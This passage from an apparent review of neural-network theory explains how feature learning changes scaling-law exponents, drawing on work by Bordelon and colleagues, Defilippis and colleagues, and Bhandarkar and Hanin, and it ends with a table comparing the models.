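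| Loss, limited by time | t^(−s) | t^(−2s/(1+s)) | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Loss, limited by model size | N^(−(a−1)) | N^(−(a−1)) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best model size | C^(1/(1+b)) | C^(2/(2+b(1+s))) | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Lowest loss | C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)) | C^(−2(a−1)/(2+b(1+s))) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

By this calculation, halving the loss on the image task takes about 15,000 times more compute instead of a million times more. A larger share of any additional compute should go into larger models, because each model now needs fewer steps to reach its limit. For easy tasks, the compute exponents are the same as with frozen features.

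The rule can't hold for every hard task if the batch size is fixed. When b(1 + s) is below 2, the best number of training steps grows more slowly than the model size. A large enough model would then have to learn roughly N directions from fewer than N examples, which no algorithm can do for a typical target of this kind. For example, with b = 1.25 and s = 0.4, the formula gives a time exponent of 0.57, but the number of examples limits it to 0.5. In such cases the formula describes gradient flow with unlimited data, and the noise of small batches must eventually slow training. Bordelon and colleagues expect this noise not to affect the exponents of hard tasks, but this can be true only if b(1 + s) is at least 2. The image task just meets this condition, with b(1 + s) = 2.15.

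### Tests on nonlinear networks

Bordelon and colleagues tested the time exponent on networks the model was not built to describe. In the first experiment, networks with four layers of weights and a width of 512 learned functions of a point on a circle. The eigenfunctions of such a network's initial kernel are sines and cosines, so the experimenters could set the difficulty exactly. If the activation function is a ReLU raised to the power p, then b = 2p. If the target's k-th Fourier coefficient is k^(−q), then s = (2q − 1)/(2p). With p = q = 1, s is ½, and feature learning should raise the exponent to 0.67. Squaring the ReLU makes the same target harder, lowering s to ¼ and the predicted exponent to 0.40.

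The losses closely followed the predicted powers across different targets and activation functions. On easy targets, feature learning lowered the loss but did not change its exponent. The formula's sharp change of behaviour at s = 1 therefore also appears in networks with nonlinear hidden layers.

For image recognition, Bordelon and colleagues used large artificial datasets so that they could train for a long time on fresh examples. On MNIST-1M, a set of handwritten digits produced by an image generator, the initial kernel of a small convolutional network gave s = 0.30. With feature learning, the predicted exponent is then 0.46, which described the loss curve well. On CIFAR-5M, the loss of a residual network at first followed the exponent predicted with feature learning, but later fell faster, especially when feature learning was strong.

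They also ran a first test on a transformer trained on web text. Early in training, the loss fell with roughly twice the lazy exponent. This result is more tentative because the theory assumes squared error, while language models use a different loss function.

The model made its successful predictions from only the initial kernel and the labels, which is impressive for such a simple model. It is less clear that its mechanism is right. Its exponent improves because all the eigenvalues grow by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate during training. A random feature model under gradient flow would have the same exponent if its learning rate grew as t^(1−χ). With steps of finite size, this growth could not continue forever in either model, because training becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue is too high.

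By contrast, in the residual network that Bordelon and colleagues followed through 64 passes, the overall size of the kernel hardly changed while its match with the labels kept improving. The rank-one part of the solvable model's kernel also improves this match, but it isn't what changes the model's exponent. Training A leaves the model's data exponent unchanged, so the model also can't explain why the small convolutional networks of Vyas and colleagues had better data exponents than their kernels.

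Part of the problem may be that models of this kind are restricted to their initial features. They can give more weight to useful combinations of their N features, but they cannot turn a neuron towards a direction outside the span of those features. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that features outside the initial span, or different training equations for A, might account for the later part of the CIFAR-5M curve.

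The formula also implies that an architecture that learns faster than another in the lazy regime should still learn faster when features change, because 2s/(1 + s) increases with s. This prediction might be useful even if the exponents are inaccurate, since developers could compare architectures by their initial kernels, without training them. Bordelon and colleagues say that the prediction needs more testing.

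### Networks that select their own directions

In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead calculated where training ends, without modelling its course, for two simple networks with weight decay on their trained weights.

The first is a diagonal network, which multiplies each input x_i by an inner weight q_i and an outer weight w_i, then adds up the results. Its output depends only on the products θ_i = w_i q_i, so it can represent only linear functions, but having two layers changes the effect of weight decay. The penalty on each pair of weights is w_i² + q_i². For a given product, this is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, where it equals 2|θ_i|. Training with weight decay is therefore the same as linear regression with a penalty on Σ_i |θ_i|, a standard statistical method called the LASSO. Unlike a ridge penalty,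 which only shrinks the weights, the LASSO sets many small ones to exactly zero, so the diagonal network selects a limited number of inputs.

The second network has neurons that square their input, with all outer weights fixed at the same value. Apart from a constant, its output is xᵀSx, where S is proportional to Σ_j v_j v_jᵀ. Weight decay on the neurons now penalizes the sum of the eigenvalues of S. The result is similar to the LASSO, except that the network can select any directions in the input space.

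In both cases, the target has the same form as the network, with power-law weights. If we order the weights θ_i (or the eigenvalues of S) by size, the square of the k-th is proportional to k^(−a). All inputs have the same variance, so the inputs alone give no hint of which directions matter. With noisy labels and the best weight decay, the loss above the noise level is proportional, up to logarithms, to

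P^(−(a−1)/a) for the diagonal network, and (P/D)^(−(a−1)/a) for the quadratic one.

The exponent (a − 1)/a is also the best a random feature model can achieve with noisy labels, but it does so only if its kernel already has large eigenvalues along the important directions. These networks learn from the labels which directions are important. The quadratic network needs D times as many examples because each direction consists of D numbers.

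For example, let D = 1,000 and P = 30,000. There are about 500,000 independent quadratic functions of the input, so a fixed kernel with no preferred directions can learn at most about 6% of a typical quadratic target. If a = 3, the quadratic network's loss is a constant times 0.10.

The amount of weight decay determines how the loss depends on the number of examples. For a quadratic network with D = 1,000, a = 2 and very little weight decay, the loss goes through the following stages, with constants left out.

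| Number of examples P | Loss above the noise level |
|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Stays near its initial value |
| 1,000 to 22,000 | Falls as (P/D)^(−1/2) |
| 22,000 to 1,000,000 | Rises, because the network fits more of the noise |
| Near 1,000,000 | Peaks, at a height that grows as weight decay shrinks |
| Above 1,000,000 | Falls as D²/P |

This is another form of the peak in the loss of random feature models near the interpolation threshold, and the right amount of weight decay again removes it. With too much weight decay, the loss starts higher but falls twice as steeply, as P^(−2(a−1)/a), until it meets the best curve. Changing the weight decay can therefore change a fitted data exponent by a factor of two, even for the same task and architecture.

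The theory also describes the trained weights. In effect, weight decay subtracts a constant from each eigenvalue of a noisy estimate of S and replaces negative values with zero. The largest eigenvalues that remain follow the target's power law. If weight decay is too weak, many small eigenvalues due to noise also remain. Defilippis and colleagues split the loss into parts due to underfitting, overfitting and imprecise estimates, and connect each part to the spectrum of the weights. Their result offers an explanation for why power-law tails in the weight spectrum of large networks are related to how well the networks predict new data, as other researchers had observed.

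Although the theory is this detailed, it does not cover training time or networks with fewer neurons than input dimensions. The formulas also rest on equations that mathematicians have proved only for a fixed amount of weight decay and a fixed ratio of P to D (or to D² for the quadratic network). Defilippis and colleagues used them far outside that range and found in extensive simulations that they remain accurate there, including the constants.

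Two 2026 papers, one by Ren and colleagues and one by Ben Arous and colleagues, do follow SGD over time in similar networks. According to Defilippis and colleagues, both assume that the hidden directions are orthogonal, that the outer weights follow a power law, and that the network is much narrower than the input dimension. Ben Arous and colleagues study squared neurons, and one of their exponents agrees with the theory of Defilippis and colleagues. Ren and colleagues study activation functions with a high information exponent, for which SGD takes a long time to find each direction. Presumably it finds the directions with the largest outer weights first. Many such discoveries could then add up to a smooth power law, as in the earlier example with groups of equal eigenvalues. Neither paper includes label noise or weight decay.

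### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no activation functions between them. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions. Its training dynamics are still nonlinear in the weights, because the gradient for each layer depends on all the others. This makes deep linear networks convenient for studying how feature learning depends on depth.

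Bordelon and Pehlevan derive DMFT equations that describe such a network throughout training, with P, N and D in proportion. The network has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Each layer's weight matrix is its random starting value plus a low-rank change that builds up during training. All the variables in the equations stay Gaussian, as they do in a random feature model, so the equations form a closed system for the correlation and response functions.

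The solutions match simulations of wide networks. Wider networks have a lower test loss. If the contribution of each layer is divided by the square root of the depth, the loss curves converge as layers are added. A version of the equations with finite steps also predicts how the best learning rate depends on width and depth. This is useful because developers often tune the learning rate on a small model and then use it on a large one. But the theory gives no power laws, because its inputs have no preferred directions.

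Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, combined depth with the single step of Ba and colleagues. For an infinitely wide network, they obtained an explicit formula for the kernel of every layer after one step. If K is the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by D, and y is the list of labels, the kernel of layer ℓ becomes

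K + (η²d_ℓ/P²) K y yᵀ K, where d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The added part again has rank one and points towards the target. It is 30 times as strong in the fourth layer as in the first.

Ridge regression with the new kernel multiplies the old prediction by the same factor, at least 1, for every input. The step therefore partly reverses the shrinkage from the ridge penalty. Without a penalty there is no shrinkage to reverse, so the step changes nothing. When the penalty is close to zero, the step lowers the bias and raises the variance, the opposite of the penalty's effect.

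This exchange is worthwhile only for certain data. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that if the inputs vary equally in all directions, no choice of step size and penalty does better than ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty. A step can help when the inputs have extra variance along a direction related to the target. Suppose there are five times as many input dimensions as examples, and the variance along this direction is 11 times that along the others. An advantage is then guaranteed if the signal-to-noise ratio is between about 0.13 and 0.48, where the signal is the squared weight of the target along the direction. Ba and colleagues found larger gains on inputs with no preferred direction, but their network was nonlinear and the gains came from learning the nonlinear part of the target, which a linear network cannot do.

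### What each model leaves out

Each model covers some aspects of feature learning at the expense of others.

| Model | Part of training covered | Power laws for | Can features leave their initial span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two large steps | The first steps, then a linear fit | None | Yes |
| Trained A | All of it | Time, data, model size, compute | No |
| Diagonal network | The end | Data | No |
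| Quadratic network | The end | Data | Yes |
| Deep linear network (DMFT) | All of it | None | Yes, but only to other linear functions |

DMFT equations also exist for deep nonlinear networks that learn features throughout training. The variables in those equations are no longer Gaussian, so a few averages do not determine their distribution. Researchers have to estimate it by simulating many random samples of a typical neuron. The equations still describe the limit of a large network, but they are much harder to turn into a formula for an exponent.
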